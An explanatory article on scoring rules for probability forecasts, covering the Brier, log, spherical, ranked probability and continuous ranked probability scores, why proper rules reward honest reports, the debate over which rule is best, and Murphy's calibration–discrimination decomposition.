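# Scoring rules for probability forecasts: how they measure accuracy and what happens when they become training targets

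## From a forecast and an outcome to a score

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Weather services use scoring rules to grade rain forecasts, forecasting websites use them to rank members, and machine-learning developers use them to test and train models. The best known is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

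Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70%. The Brier score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A colleague who said 50% would get 0.25 in either case. One score can't show whether 70% was the right probability for that day, since a 70% forecast allows for both rain and no rain, so people average the score over many forecasts before drawing strong conclusions.

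A probability forecast is a stated probability, written q, that a defined event will happen. The question resolves when somebody establishes the outcome, written y. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the rulebook of a public forecasting site, shows how much work this can take. The site's staff settle most questions from credible news reports and, unless a question specifies otherwise, count deadlines in Pacific Time. They void a conditional question if its condition is never met. When the facts are in dispute, they may consult outside experts or void the question, and their decision is final. The scoring rule takes y as given, even though y depends on somebody's ruling as well as on what happened.

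### What Brier wanted from a score

By 1950, meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to check forecasts against the weather, a task they call verification. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier, a statistician at the US Weather Bureau, attributed much of the trouble to the effect of grading on forecasters. The forecast that scores best may not be the most useful one. A forecaster can then ignore the grading scheme or choose the forecast that will score best, which Brier called "hedging" or "playing the system". This is tempting because it is often easier to work out how each possible forecast would score than to predict the weather. Brier thought a satisfactory scheme should "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". He doubted that any scheme could do this in general, but thought one could for probability forecasts.

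Brier had favoured probability forecasts since at least 1944. Lyons, in a blog post on the origins of the score, quotes a Weather Bureau paper from that year in which Brier argued that using probabilities would make forecasts more valuable and simpler to verify. Brier also held that the forecaster's duty ends with accurate and unbiased estimates of the probabilities. The farmer or the pilot then decides what to do about a 30% chance of rain.

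The 1950 proposal covers any event that must fall into exactly one of r classes. On each occasion the forecaster gives a probability to every class. The error for each class is the difference between its probability and its outcome (1 for the class that occurred, 0 for the rest). The score is the sum of the squared errors across classes, averaged over all occasions.

Brier illustrated the score with ten actual forecasts of rain or no rain, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who knew that frequency but could not tell the occasions apart would do best to say 30% every time, and would score 0.42. One who relied on climate records and said 20% every time would score 0.44. The small difference between 0.42 and 0.44 comes from knowing that the period was wetter than usual. The much larger difference between 0.42 and 0.19 comes from telling the occasions apart.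 Brier wrote that anyone who hoped to beat the system with unjustified zeros and ones was fooling only himself. A forecaster who declared "no rain" with certainty on all ten occasions would be right seven times but still score 0.60.

Members of the Bureau's short-range forecasting section had already tried the score for several months on forecasts of rain and snow over six-hour periods. Some objected at first, which Brier attributed mostly to misunderstanding and to their disappointment at how rarely they could forecast precipitation with any confidence. Glahn (1993), in *Remarks preceding the award to Glenn W Brier*, recalled that Brier was too modest to call it anything but the P score, though it became known as the Brier score.

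### Two formulas and two scales

For yes-or-no questions most people now use a shorter version. With q the stated probability of "yes" and y the outcome,

Brier score = (q − y)²,

averaged over all questions. McNulty (1988), in *A New Measure of Forecast Skill Using the Brier Score*, traces this modification to a 1963 paper by Frederick Sanders and notes that the US National Weather Service wrote it into its verification plan in 1982. It runs from 0, for certainty that proves right every time, to 1, for certainty that proves wrong every time.

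Brier's own version runs from 0 to 2. If there are several possible answers, with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, it is

(q₁ − y₁)² + (q₂ − y₂)² + … + (qᵣ − yᵣ)²,

again averaged over questions. All the probability on a wrong answer costs 1 for that answer and another 1 for the right answer, which received nothing. On a yes-or-no question the "no" term always equals the "yes" term, because the probability of "no" is 1 − q. The original version therefore gives exactly double the short one. GJ Open uses the original, so a 70% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.18 there and 0.09 at the Weather Service. For a question with three answers, a forecast of 60%, 10% and 30% scores 0.4² + 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.26 if the 60% answer turns out to be correct.

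Published scores use both scales, often without a label. McNulty lists ten forecasters at the Topeka office whose rain forecasts in the winter of 1987–88 scored between 0.038 and 0.117 on the short scale. Brier's forecaster scored 0.19 on the long scale, which converts to 0.095 on the short one and falls within the Topeka range. Without the conversion, even the worst of the ten would look far better than Brier's forecaster. Readers can tell the scales apart by checking the score for a constant forecast of 50%, which is 0.25 on the short scale and 0.50 on the long one.

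### Points and corners

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome on a line from 0 to 1. The outcome is at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast is therefore 0.3 from the outcome if the event happens, for a score of 0.09, and 0.7 from it otherwise, for a score of 0.49.

With three possible answers, the line becomes a triangle. Each corner represents certainty in one answer, and every forecast is a point on the triangle or its edges. The squared distances from the 60–10–30 forecast to the three corners are 0.26, 1.26 and 0.86, which are its scores under the three outcomes. An even split is at the centre and scores two thirds under every outcome. Moving a forecast towards one corner improves its score if that answer is correct, but worsens its score for at least one other answer.

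The same picture works for several related questions at once, and there it leads to a theorem. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, consider two events of which one includes the other. Let F be "it rains tomorrow" and E be "more than 10 mm of rain falls". A forecast for the pair is a point in a square, with the probability of E along one side and that of F along the other. Only three of the four corners can occur, because heavy rain without rain is impossible. Now suppose somebody gives 95% to E and 55% to F. These numbers contradict each other, since E cannot be more likely than F, and the point lies outside the triangle that joins the three possible corners. The nearest point of that triangle is 75% for both. Moving there brings the forecast closer to all three corners at once:

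| What happens | Total score for 95% and 55% | Total score for 75% and 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 0.205 | 0.125 |
| Light rain | 1.105 | 0.625 |
| No rain | 1.205 | 1.125 |

So the contradictory forecast scores worse than a consistent one whatever the weather. Bruno de Finetti had studied this connection for squared distance, and Predd and colleagues prove it for a broad class of scoring rules. For every forecast that violates the laws of probability, some consistent forecast scores better under every possible outcome, and this is never true of a forecast that is already consistent.

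But consistency is a weak requirement, because a forecaster who gives 10% to everything that happens and 90% to everything that doesn't can still be perfectly consistent. To see how the score affects honesty, we have to consider what the forecaster believes.

### Why an honest report scores best

Let p be the probability that the forecaster really believes, and q the one the forecaster reports. Before the outcome is in, the forecaster can work out an expected score, which is the average of the two possible scores weighted by how likely each is. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and the score is q². So

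expected score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Multiplying out gives p − 2pq + q². Adding and subtracting p² then splits this into two pieces:

expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Only the second term contains q. It is a square, so its minimum is zero, which it reaches only when q = p. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting p. The first term, p(1 − p), can't be lowered by any choice of report. It measures how unpredictable the event is to someone who believes p, and is 0.25 for a coin toss and approaches 0 as p approaches 0 or 1.

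With p = 0.7, an honest report has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Reporting 100% instead adds 0.3² and brings it to 0.30. Smaller exaggerations add much less. In an example from Predd and colleagues, a forecaster who believes 60% reports 65%, which raises the expected score from 0.24 to 0.2425, a difference of 0.05². The incentive to be honest is therefore weak close to the forecaster's true belief and grows with the square of the exaggeration, so a forecaster gains little by deciding carefully between 60% and 61%.

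One can run the argument on frequencies instead of beliefs, and Sangster (1986), in *Why the Brier Score Is a "Proper" Scoring System*, did so for fellow employees of the National Weather Service. Their rain forecasts could take twelve values: 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. Collect all M occasions on which a forecaster gave the same probability f, and say that rain fell on R of them. The part of their total squared error that depends on f is Mf² − 2Rf. Its slope, 2Mf − 2R, is zero at f = R/M. So the best number to attach to a group of days is the share of those days on which it rained. (Agreement of this kind between stated probabilities and frequencies goes by the name of calibration.)

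Sangster also warned against correcting the share by adding days that don't belong in the group. If rain has followed the 30% forecasts too often, a forecaster could also give 30% to a few days that are certain to be dry, until the share falls to 30%. The share would then look right, but each of those days would score 0.09 instead of the 0 that an honest 0% forecast would have scored. A forecaster properly controls only the probability given to each day.

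The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) present the two versions of the argument as exercises. In the first, Alice believes the true probability of a repeated event and Babur believes a wrong one. Both report what they believe, and in the long run Alice gets the better score, even though Babur is just as honest. In the second, Babur is tempted to report a probability other than the one he believes, but he expects a worse score if he does. The algebra is the same in both, but p is the true probability in the first exercise and the believed probability in the second.

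### Why square the distance

Sangster wrote his note because someone had asked him, "Why square anything?" The plain distance between forecast and outcome, |q − y|, looks like a more natural score. A 70% forecast would score 0.3 if the event happened and 0.7 if it didn't.

The trouble shows up in the expected score. With probability p the distance is 1 − q, and with probability 1 − p it is q, so the expected distance is

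p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p).

As a function of q this is a straight line, and a straight line has its lowest point at one end. If p is above one half the line slopes downwards, and the best report is 1. If p is below one half the best report is 0. At exactly one half the line is flat and every report does equally well. A forecaster who believes 70% should therefore claim certainty:

| Report | Expected squared distance | Expected absolute distance |
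|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Squaring the distance makes the effect of raising a forecast depend on how high it already is. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and raises the reported probability by one percentage point. Under absolute distance, the penalty falls by 0.01 if the event happens and rises by 0.01 if it does not. Since the forecaster thinks the event is more likely than not, each increase lowers the expected penalty, all the way to 100%. Under squared distance, the penalty falls by about 2(1 − q) × 0.01 if the event happens and rises by about 2q × 0.01 if it does not, where q is the reported probability. As q rises, the possible reduction shrinks and the possible increase grows. Weighted by their probabilities, the two balance when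 q equals p, the probability the forecaster believes. Raising q further increases the expected penalty.

An obvious way to reward forecasters, giving them as many points as the probability they put on what happened, has the same fault as absolute distance. A forecaster who said 70% gets 0.7 points if the answer is yes and 0.3 if it is no, which is one minus the absolute distance in each case. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the scoring guide of another forecasting site, gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will land on six. The true probability is about 17%, but reporting 17% earns 0.72 points on average, while reporting 5% earns 0.80.

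Zhang and Ding, in *Scoring Rules*, a chapter of a university course on forecasting, arrive at this rule as the second of two drafts. Their first draft has forecasters bet one point at even odds. It cannot separate a person who knows that certain events have a 60% chance from another, Jean, who thinks all of them certain, because the two always place the same bet. Awarding the stated probability as points lets forecasters state their degree of confidence, and then makes it profitable to misstate it. The repair they describe is to subtract a penalty that grows with the square of the probabilities. Written as a reward, the Brier score on the 0 to 2 scale comes to

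2 × (probability given to what happened) − 1 − (sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities).

The first term is twice the naive reward. The sum of squares is subtracted from it and is largest when all the probability is on one answer, so a forecaster whose belief is 70% lowers their expected score by reporting 100%.

### Proper and strictly proper rules

A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score, whatever that probability is. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper because (q − p)² is zero only at q = p. Absolute distance is not proper. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) credit the term to a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy, and the idea to I. J. Good. Good proposed another strictly proper rule,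 the log score, in 1952. Predd and colleagues use "proper" for what most others call "strictly proper".

Some rules are proper but not strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery's example is the zero-one score, which gives a forecaster one point if the answer with the highest stated probability turns out to be right, and nothing otherwise. Someone who believes 70% can expect 0.7 points for saying 70%, 51% or 99%. No forecast has a higher expected score than the honest one, so the rule is proper, but the forecaster has no reason to prefer 70% to 99%.

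Properness depends on expected scores, and a change that looks harmless can destroy it. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds point out that hardly anyone can say what a Brier score of 0.086 means, since its units are squared probabilities. A group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, received this score on the ForecastBench benchmark. Kučinskas and colleagues propose the Brier Index, which is one minus the square root of the average Brier score, expressed as a percentage, so 0.086 becomes 70.6%. A higher index always goes with a lower Brier score, so the ranking of forecasters stays the same, and they conclude that the index is also strictly proper.

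A reader pointed out in a comment under the post that this conclusion does not follow. For a single question, the square root undoes the square, and the index becomes one minus the absolute distance. A forecaster who believes 70% then expects an index of 58% from an honest report and 70% from claiming certainty. Over a large number of independent questions, the average score settles close to its expected value and the incentive to exaggerate almost disappears. The index therefore does little harm for displaying results from a big benchmark, but using it to award a prize for one forecast would have the same defect as the die example.

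### What the proof takes for granted

The derivation is short, and it relies on three assumptions.

The calculation applies to a forecaster who cares only about minimizing the expected score, which is the average of the two possible scores weighted by their probabilities. A forecaster who mainly wants to win a contest or avoid one embarrassing miss may do better by reporting a probability other than p.

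The algebra holds p fixed while q varies, which assumes that the report does not affect the outcome. If a published forecast that a bank will fail frightens its depositors into withdrawing their money, p changes with q. The forecaster can then influence the term p(1 − p), so a report can lower the expected score by making the event more predictable.

The last assumption is that whatever adjusts the forecasts responds to the expected score. The proof identifies the forecast with the lowest expected score but not how to reach it. A person who revises a habit after a handful of results, or an algorithm that changes a model after each batch of examples, responds to actual scores on a limited sample, and those changes may not lead to the minimum. Later sections show how each of the three assumptions fails in some real use of scoring rules.

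Which of them matters most depends on how the score is used. When it is used to judge a forecaster, the score grades forecasts that already exist, and it changes later ones only if the forecaster reacts to it. In training by loss, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters to make the average score small, which Gneiting and Raftery treat as a general method of statistical estimation. The slope of (q − y)² is 2(q − y), so after every example the algorithm can compute which way to move q and how strongly. In training by reward, the method used in reinforcement learning, a model produces a response that contains a forecast, receives the negative of its Brier score as a reward, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of responses that received higher rewards than others. The algorithm uses the reward rather than the slope, and a reward of −0.09 does not by itself indicate whether a higher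 or a lower probability would have received a higher reward.

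## Other proper scoring rules and where they disagree

Squared distance is not the only score under which honesty pays. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A 70% forecast scores −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if the event happens and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it doesn't. (These are natural logarithms. Another base multiplies every score by the same constant.)

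The spherical score divides the same probability by √(q₁² + q₂² + …), the length of the whole forecast treated as a vector. This scales every forecast to length one, placing it on a sphere, which gives the score its name. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the rule to psychology in the 1960s. Written as a loss for a yes-or-no question, it is 1 − q/√(q² + (1 − q)²) when the event happens.

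| Probability on what happened | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 9.21 | 0.9999 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite | 1 |

The Brier and spherical penalties level off near the bottom of the table, while the log penalty keeps growing. All three fall as the probability on the right answer rises, so they rank forecasters in the same order on any single yes-or-no question. Their averages over many questions can rank forecasters differently. Suppose Ana and Ben answer many yes-or-no questions, and each favours the right answer 95% of the time. Ana always gives 99.9% to the answer she favours, and Ben always gives 80%. Ana has the better Brier score, 0.050 against 0.070, but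 Ben has the better log score, 0.29 against 0.35.

Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The only ranking that all proper rules are sure to share is that, in the long run, no one scores better than a forecaster who reports the true probabilities.

### A recipe for every proper rule

All proper rules come from one construction. Take a concave function H of the probability, meaning one whose graph bends downwards like an arch, and set

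loss = H(q) + H′(q)(y − q),

where H′(q) is the slope of the arch at q. For a given report q, this formula describes the straight line that touches the arch at q. The loss is the height of that line at the right-hand end, y = 1, if the event happens, and at the left-hand end, y = 0, if it doesn't.

The arch H(q) = q(1 − q), for example, gives the Brier score. Its slope is 1 − 2q, so the loss is q(1 − q) + (1 − 2q)(1 − q) = (1 − q)² if the event happens and q(1 − q) − (1 − 2q)q = q² if it doesn't.

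Under any such rule, a forecaster who believes p minimizes expected loss by reporting p. If the forecaster reports q, the expected loss is the height at p of the line that touches the arch at q, which is H(q) + H′(q)(p − q). The arch never rises above a line that touches it, so this height is at least H(p), and reporting p achieves exactly H(p). If the arch has no straight stretches, every other report gives a higher expected loss, and the rule is strictly proper.

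The zero-one score is proper but not strictly proper because its H has straight stretches. When the score is written as a loss, H rises in a straight line to a peak at 50%, then falls in a straight line. All reports between 50% and 100% share the same tangent line, so the rule scores them identically.

Conversely, every proper rule comes from an arch. Under any scoring rule, the expected loss from a fixed report is a straight line in p. Under a proper rule, honest reporting gives the lowest expected loss at each p, so the honest forecaster's expected loss follows the lower edge of all these lines. The lower edge of a set of straight lines is always concave. The theorem needs one technical condition, that only certainty in a wrong answer may receive an infinite penalty.

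John McCarthy characterised proper scoring rules for questions with a finite number of possible answers in 1956, and Leonard Savage developed the result in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery made it rigorous and extended it to forecasts of almost any kind of quantity. They treat scores as rewards, so their version uses a convex function instead of the concave one used for losses.

The function H is the expected score of an honest forecaster, and statisticians call it the entropy of the rule. For the log score it is −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), the entropy of information theory. For the spherical score it is 1 − √(q² + (1 − q)²). The recipe can also turn an improper rule into a proper one. Under absolute distance, an honest forecaster's expected score is 2q(1 − q), and using that as H gives twice the Brier score.

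### What a wrong report costs

The gap at p between the arch and the line that touches it at q is the expected cost of reporting q when the truth is p. Statisticians call this gap a divergence. For the Brier score it is (q − p)², the term that carried the proof of honesty in the previous section. For the log score it is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Under the Brier score, the expected extra loss from misreporting a probability depends only on the distance between the reported and true probabilities. Under the log score, it also depends on where the two probabilities lie and which is the true one. If the true probability is 50% and the report is 1%, the extra loss is 0.24 under the Brier score and 1.61 under the log score. Swapping the two probabilities leaves the extra Brier loss at 0.24 but reduces the extra log loss to 0.64.

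### A score as a sum of decisions

A proper score measures how well decisions based on forecasts turn out. Suppose a fruit grower must choose whether to protect the trees against frost. Let c be the loss from protecting them needlessly and 1 − c the loss from leaving them exposed to a frost, in units that make the two add up to 1. If the chance of frost is p, protecting the trees has an expected loss of (1 − p)c and leaving them exposed has an expected loss of p(1 − c), so protecting them is better whenever p is greater than c. If an unprotected frost is nine times as bad as needless protection, then c = 0.1, and the grower should protect the trees whenever the chance of frost is above 10%.

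Now imagine many users of the same forecast, each with a different threshold c, who all act when the reported q exceeds their threshold. If the event happens, everyone with a threshold above q has failed to act and loses 1 − c. If it does not, everyone with a threshold below q has acted for nothing and loses c. Spread the users evenly between 0 and 1 with weight 2, and their total loss when the event happens is

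2 × ∫ (1 − c) dc from q to 1 = (1 − q)².

When the event doesn't happen, the total loss is 2 ∫₀^q c dc = q². The Brier score is therefore the total loss of users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989) made this connection between scoring rules and problems with two possible decisions. Apart from technical details, every proper rule for yes-or-no questions is such a sum, and the rules differ only in how much weight each threshold gets. The weight at threshold c is −H″(c), which measures how sharply the arch bends there. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the manual for the scoringrules software library, gives the weight as 2 for the Brier score and 1/(c(1 − c)) for the log score. For the spherical score, the formula gives 1/(c² + (1 − c)²)^(3/2).

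| Threshold | Brier weight | Log weight | Spherical weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 2 | 11 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 2 | 101 | 1.0 |

The weights are symmetric around 50%, so 99% has the same weight as 1%. Weights can only be compared within a column, because multiplying a score by a constant doesn't change the incentives. The log score gives by far the most weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%, and the spherical score gives the most to those near 50%. A rule is strictly proper if every range of thresholds, however narrow, has some weight. Putting all the weight at 50% gives the zero-one score.

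A wrong report misleads only the users whose thresholds lie between the report and the truth. This is why the scoring rules disagree about whose error is worse, Ana's or Ben's. Their favoured answers were right 95% of the time. Ana's report of 99.9% misleads users with thresholds between 95% and 99.9%, and Ben's report of 80% misleads those with thresholds between 80% and 95%. Ben's range is three times as wide, so a rule that weights all thresholds equally penalises his error more. The log score penalises Ana's error more because it gives very large weights to thresholds near 100%, where her range lies.

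### When the event is rare

The difference between the rules is greatest for rare events. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening and a forecaster puts it at 0.01%, too low by a factor of a hundred. The expected Brier cost of this error is (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001. That is as much as somebody would lose by reporting 51% for a fair coin. The expected log cost is

0.01 × ln 100 + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.9999) = 0.046 − 0.010 = 0.036.

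An honest forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.0099 and a log score of 0.056 on such a question. The error raises the expected Brier score to just under 0.01, which is about 1% worse, and the expected log score to 0.092, which is about 65% worse.

Whether the error matters depends on who is using the forecast. An insurer who charged 0.01% of the insured sum when the true risk was 1% would collect a hundredth of the expected claims. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would leave it at home whether the chance of rain was 0.01% or 1%. The log score gives heavy weight to decisions like the insurer's, while the Brier score gives them almost none.

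But the log score can't make up for a lack of data. If 100 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens. In that case, the forecaster who said 0.01% gets the better total score under both rules.

### The argument over which rule is best

Many scoring rules reward honesty, so singling one out requires another criterion. The economist Reinhard Selten wanted to compare theories that assign probabilities to the results of experiments. His *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998) shows that, apart from changes of scale, the Brier score is the only rule with four properties he specifies.

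One of these properties is neutrality, which requires a symmetric divergence: the penalty for reporting r when the truth is p must equal the penalty for reporting p when the truth is r. This has some appeal when two theories compete and nobody knows which is right, since neither mistake starts out with a heavier penalty. The log score isn't neutral because the Kullback–Leibler divergence isn't symmetric. Yet symmetry is hard to defend for every use. If the truth is 1% and the report is 0.01%, an insurer relying on the report goes bankrupt. If the values are swapped, the insurer charges too much and loses customers. The log score penalizes the first error more (0.036 versus 0.009), which is at least plausible, while the Brier score penalizes both equally.

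Daniel Friedman made the related argument that reports closer to the truth, by some measure of distance, should always have better expected scores. He proved that the Brier and spherical scores meet this condition and conjectured that the log score does not meet it for any distance. Robert Nau replied that the condition only adds a kind of transitivity among forecasts that is hard to justify. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) recounts this exchange and favors the log score.

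Bickel's main reason is locality. The log score depends only on the probability of the answer that turned out to be right, and with more than two answers it is the only proper rule of this kind, apart from changes of scale. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved this in 1966 for rules that vary smoothly with the probability, and McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, shows that the smoothness condition is unnecessary. The Brier and spherical scores also depend on how the forecaster divided the rest of the probability among the wrong answers. Take a question with four possible answers:

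| Forecast (right answer first) | Brier, 0 to 2 scale | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 40%, 0%, 0% | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| 55%, 15%, 15%, 15% | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The first forecaster gave the right answer more probability, but has a worse score under two of the three rules.

Bickel checked how often this would matter in an exam at Stanford University. Students in a graduate decision analysis course answered 15 multiple-choice questions by giving a probability to each of four answers, and the instructors graded them with the log score. Bickel rescored 1,030 students from five years under the other rules. The rankings over the whole exam were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.991 between the log and quadratic scores, but they differed more on some single questions. On one question, a tenth of the students would have dropped by at least 21% of the class ranking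 under the quadratic score. On another, 28% of the class would have been part of a pair in which the student who gave the right answer a lower probability scored as well as or better than the other student.

This would be awkward for a teacher. It matters less when scores are averaged over hundreds of questions, where Bickel's own figures suggest that the rules will often agree. The objection doesn't apply to questions with only two answers, because the probability of the right answer determines the probability of the wrong one.

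Locality also fits well with Bayesian statistics. If each forecast takes account of the earlier outcomes, the probabilities a forecaster gave to a series of outcomes multiply to give the probability of the whole series, and adding log scores is equivalent to this multiplication. Suppose two forecasters are treated as rival hypotheses that are equally plausible at the start. If one finishes with a total log score that is lower by 2, then by Bayes' theorem the odds are e², or about 7 to 1, in that forecaster's favour. No other proper rule agrees with this calculation in general. This is a good reason to use the log score for choosing between complete theories of the data, but it carries less weight when both forecasters are known to be imperfect and the question is whose advice to follow.

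The usual complaint about the log score is that its penalty can be infinite. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens, even through a typing error, has an infinitely bad average however good the other forecasts are. Defenders can reply that this penalty is right for calling something impossible when it wasn't, since later success doesn't make the claim true. In practice, an organiser can refuse forecasts below some floor. With a floor of 0.1%, the worst possible penalty is 6.9, but forecasters can no longer report a one-in-a-million chance.

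In Bickel's calculations, the log score usually gives risk-averse forecasters the least reason to depart from honest reports, despite the threat of a huge penalty. This holds when the scores are scaled so that certainty in the right answer earns full marks and an even split earns none. Other ways of matching the scales can reverse the result.

Schervish's reading suggests choosing a rule by the decisions that the forecasts will serve. Andreas Buja and colleagues proposed setting the weights by how serious each of the two kinds of error is, and Robert Winkler argued for asymmetric rules in some settings. A flood agency that must decide on evacuations at chances of around 5% could use a rule with most of its weight near 5%. But a published forecast has many users, and nobody knows all their thresholds. Weighting all thresholds equally is still a choice, and a poor one if most of the users are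 insurers. The users' decisions are a better guide than axioms when they are known. Otherwise, it is sensible to calculate both the Brier and the log score, since a disagreement between them usually points to forecasts near 0% or 100% that deserve a closer look.

### Near misses and numerical forecasts

When the possible outcomes have an order, such as dry, light rain and heavy rain, the Brier and log scores ignore it. Suppose heavy rain falls after one forecaster was certain of light rain and another of a dry day. Both get a Brier score of 2 on the 0 to 2 scale and an infinite log score, although the first was much closer.

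The ranked probability score repairs this by scoring cumulative probabilities. It replaces the three categories with the questions "Will it be dry?" and "Will it be dry or have light rain?", and adds up the Brier scores for the two. When heavy rain falls, the answer to both questions is no:

| Forecast | Probability of dry | Probability of dry or light rain | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
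| Certain of light rain | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Certain of a dry day | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The ranked probability score also distinguishes between less extreme forecasts. Forecasts of 20–50–30 and 50–20–30 for the three categories both have a Brier score of 0.78 when heavy rain falls, but their ranked probability scores are 0.53 and 0.74. The ranked probability score is proper because it is a sum of proper scores.

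For a numerical quantity such as millimetres of rain, one can ask the same kind of question at every possible value. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the quantity will be at most x. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is the Brier score for the event "at most x", integrated over all thresholds x:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where y is now the observed number and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to 10 mm and 20 mm of rain, and 12 mm falls. Between 10 and 20, the forecast probability is one half at every threshold, so the squared error is 0.25 over a stretch of 10 mm and zero elsewhere. The CRPS is 2.5 mm.

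The CRPS has the same unit as the quantity being forecast. If the forecaster names a single number, it equals the absolute error, so a forecast of exactly 15 mm would have scored 3. Probability forecasts can therefore be compared with single-number forecasts. Absolute error rewards exaggeration when forecasters must report a probability, but the CRPS does not, because it scores the whole distribution. A forecaster who believes in equal chances of 10 and 20 mm expects a score of 2.5 for saying so and 5 for naming 15 mm. The CRPS is strictly proper for all distributions with a finite mean, and according to Waghmare and Ziegel it is the most popular rule in meteorology for numerical quantities.

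The log score can also be used for forecasts of a number, where it depends on the forecast's probability density at the observed value. José-Miguel Bernardo defended this property, called locality, arguing that only the probability immediately around the true value should count towards a scientist's assessment. Gneiting and Raftery consider this debatable, since atmospheric scientists want to give credit for probability placed nearby. They also describe how the score failed in a 2005 forecasting competition, where the observed values were discrete but competitors could submit continuous densities. A competitor could put a tall, narrow spike on each possible value and get excellent log scores without knowing any better which value would come up. This does not work with the CRPS, because a narrow spike contains little probability however tall it is.

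Days with a wide spread of possible outcomes contribute most to the average CRPS, because an honest forecaster expects a score of about 0.56σ for a bell-shaped forecast with standard deviation σ. The CRPS also handles rare extremes poorly, as the Brier score does. One remedy is to multiply the squared error at each threshold by a weight, for instance to give rainfall above 50 mm more influence.

No such choice solves the problem completely. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, under weak conditions, a forecast can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible and still be wrong about the far tail of the distribution. With the log score, for example, mixing one part in a million of a distribution with far more extreme values into a correct forecast worsens the expected score by at most about a millionth. Yet the new forecast can overstate the probability of large enough values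 by any factor.

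## Splitting an average score into calibration and discrimination

Two forecasters can have the same average Brier score but different faults. One may separate likely events from unlikely ones very well but give them inaccurate probabilities, while the other's probabilities may match how often the events happen but hardly vary from question to question. In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to measure the two faults separately by splitting the average score into three terms.

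### Murphy's three terms

Put all the questions that received the same stated probability into one group. Group k contains nₖ of the N questions, qₖ is the probability stated for them, and oₖ is the share of them in which the event happened. The share over all N questions is the base rate, ō. Then

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty,

with

miscalibration = Σ (nₖ/N)(qₖ − oₖ)²,

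discrimination = Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)²,

uncertainty = ō(1 − ō).

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the probability forecast for each group of events and how often those events happened. Murphy called it "reliability", although a higher value means worse calibration. Discrimination, which Murphy called "resolution", measures how far each group's event frequency is from the base rate. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen and is largest when half of them do.

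The formula follows from the calculation that showed why honest forecasts get the best average score. If a forecaster gives probability q to a group of events that happen with frequency o, the average score is o(1 − o) + (q − o)². Averaged over the groups, the second term is the miscalibration. The first term averages to ō(1 − ō) minus the variance of the group frequencies, and this variance is the discrimination. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) credits the split into two terms to Sanders's 1963 paper, and the further split of the first term to Murphy.

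Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions, saying 80% for 50 of them and 20% for the other 50. The event happens in 40 of the first 50 questions and 10 of the second 50. Both stated probabilities match the frequencies, so miscalibration is 0. The base rate is 50% and each group is 30 points away from it, so discrimination is 0.3² = 0.09. Uncertainty is 0.25, and the score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16.

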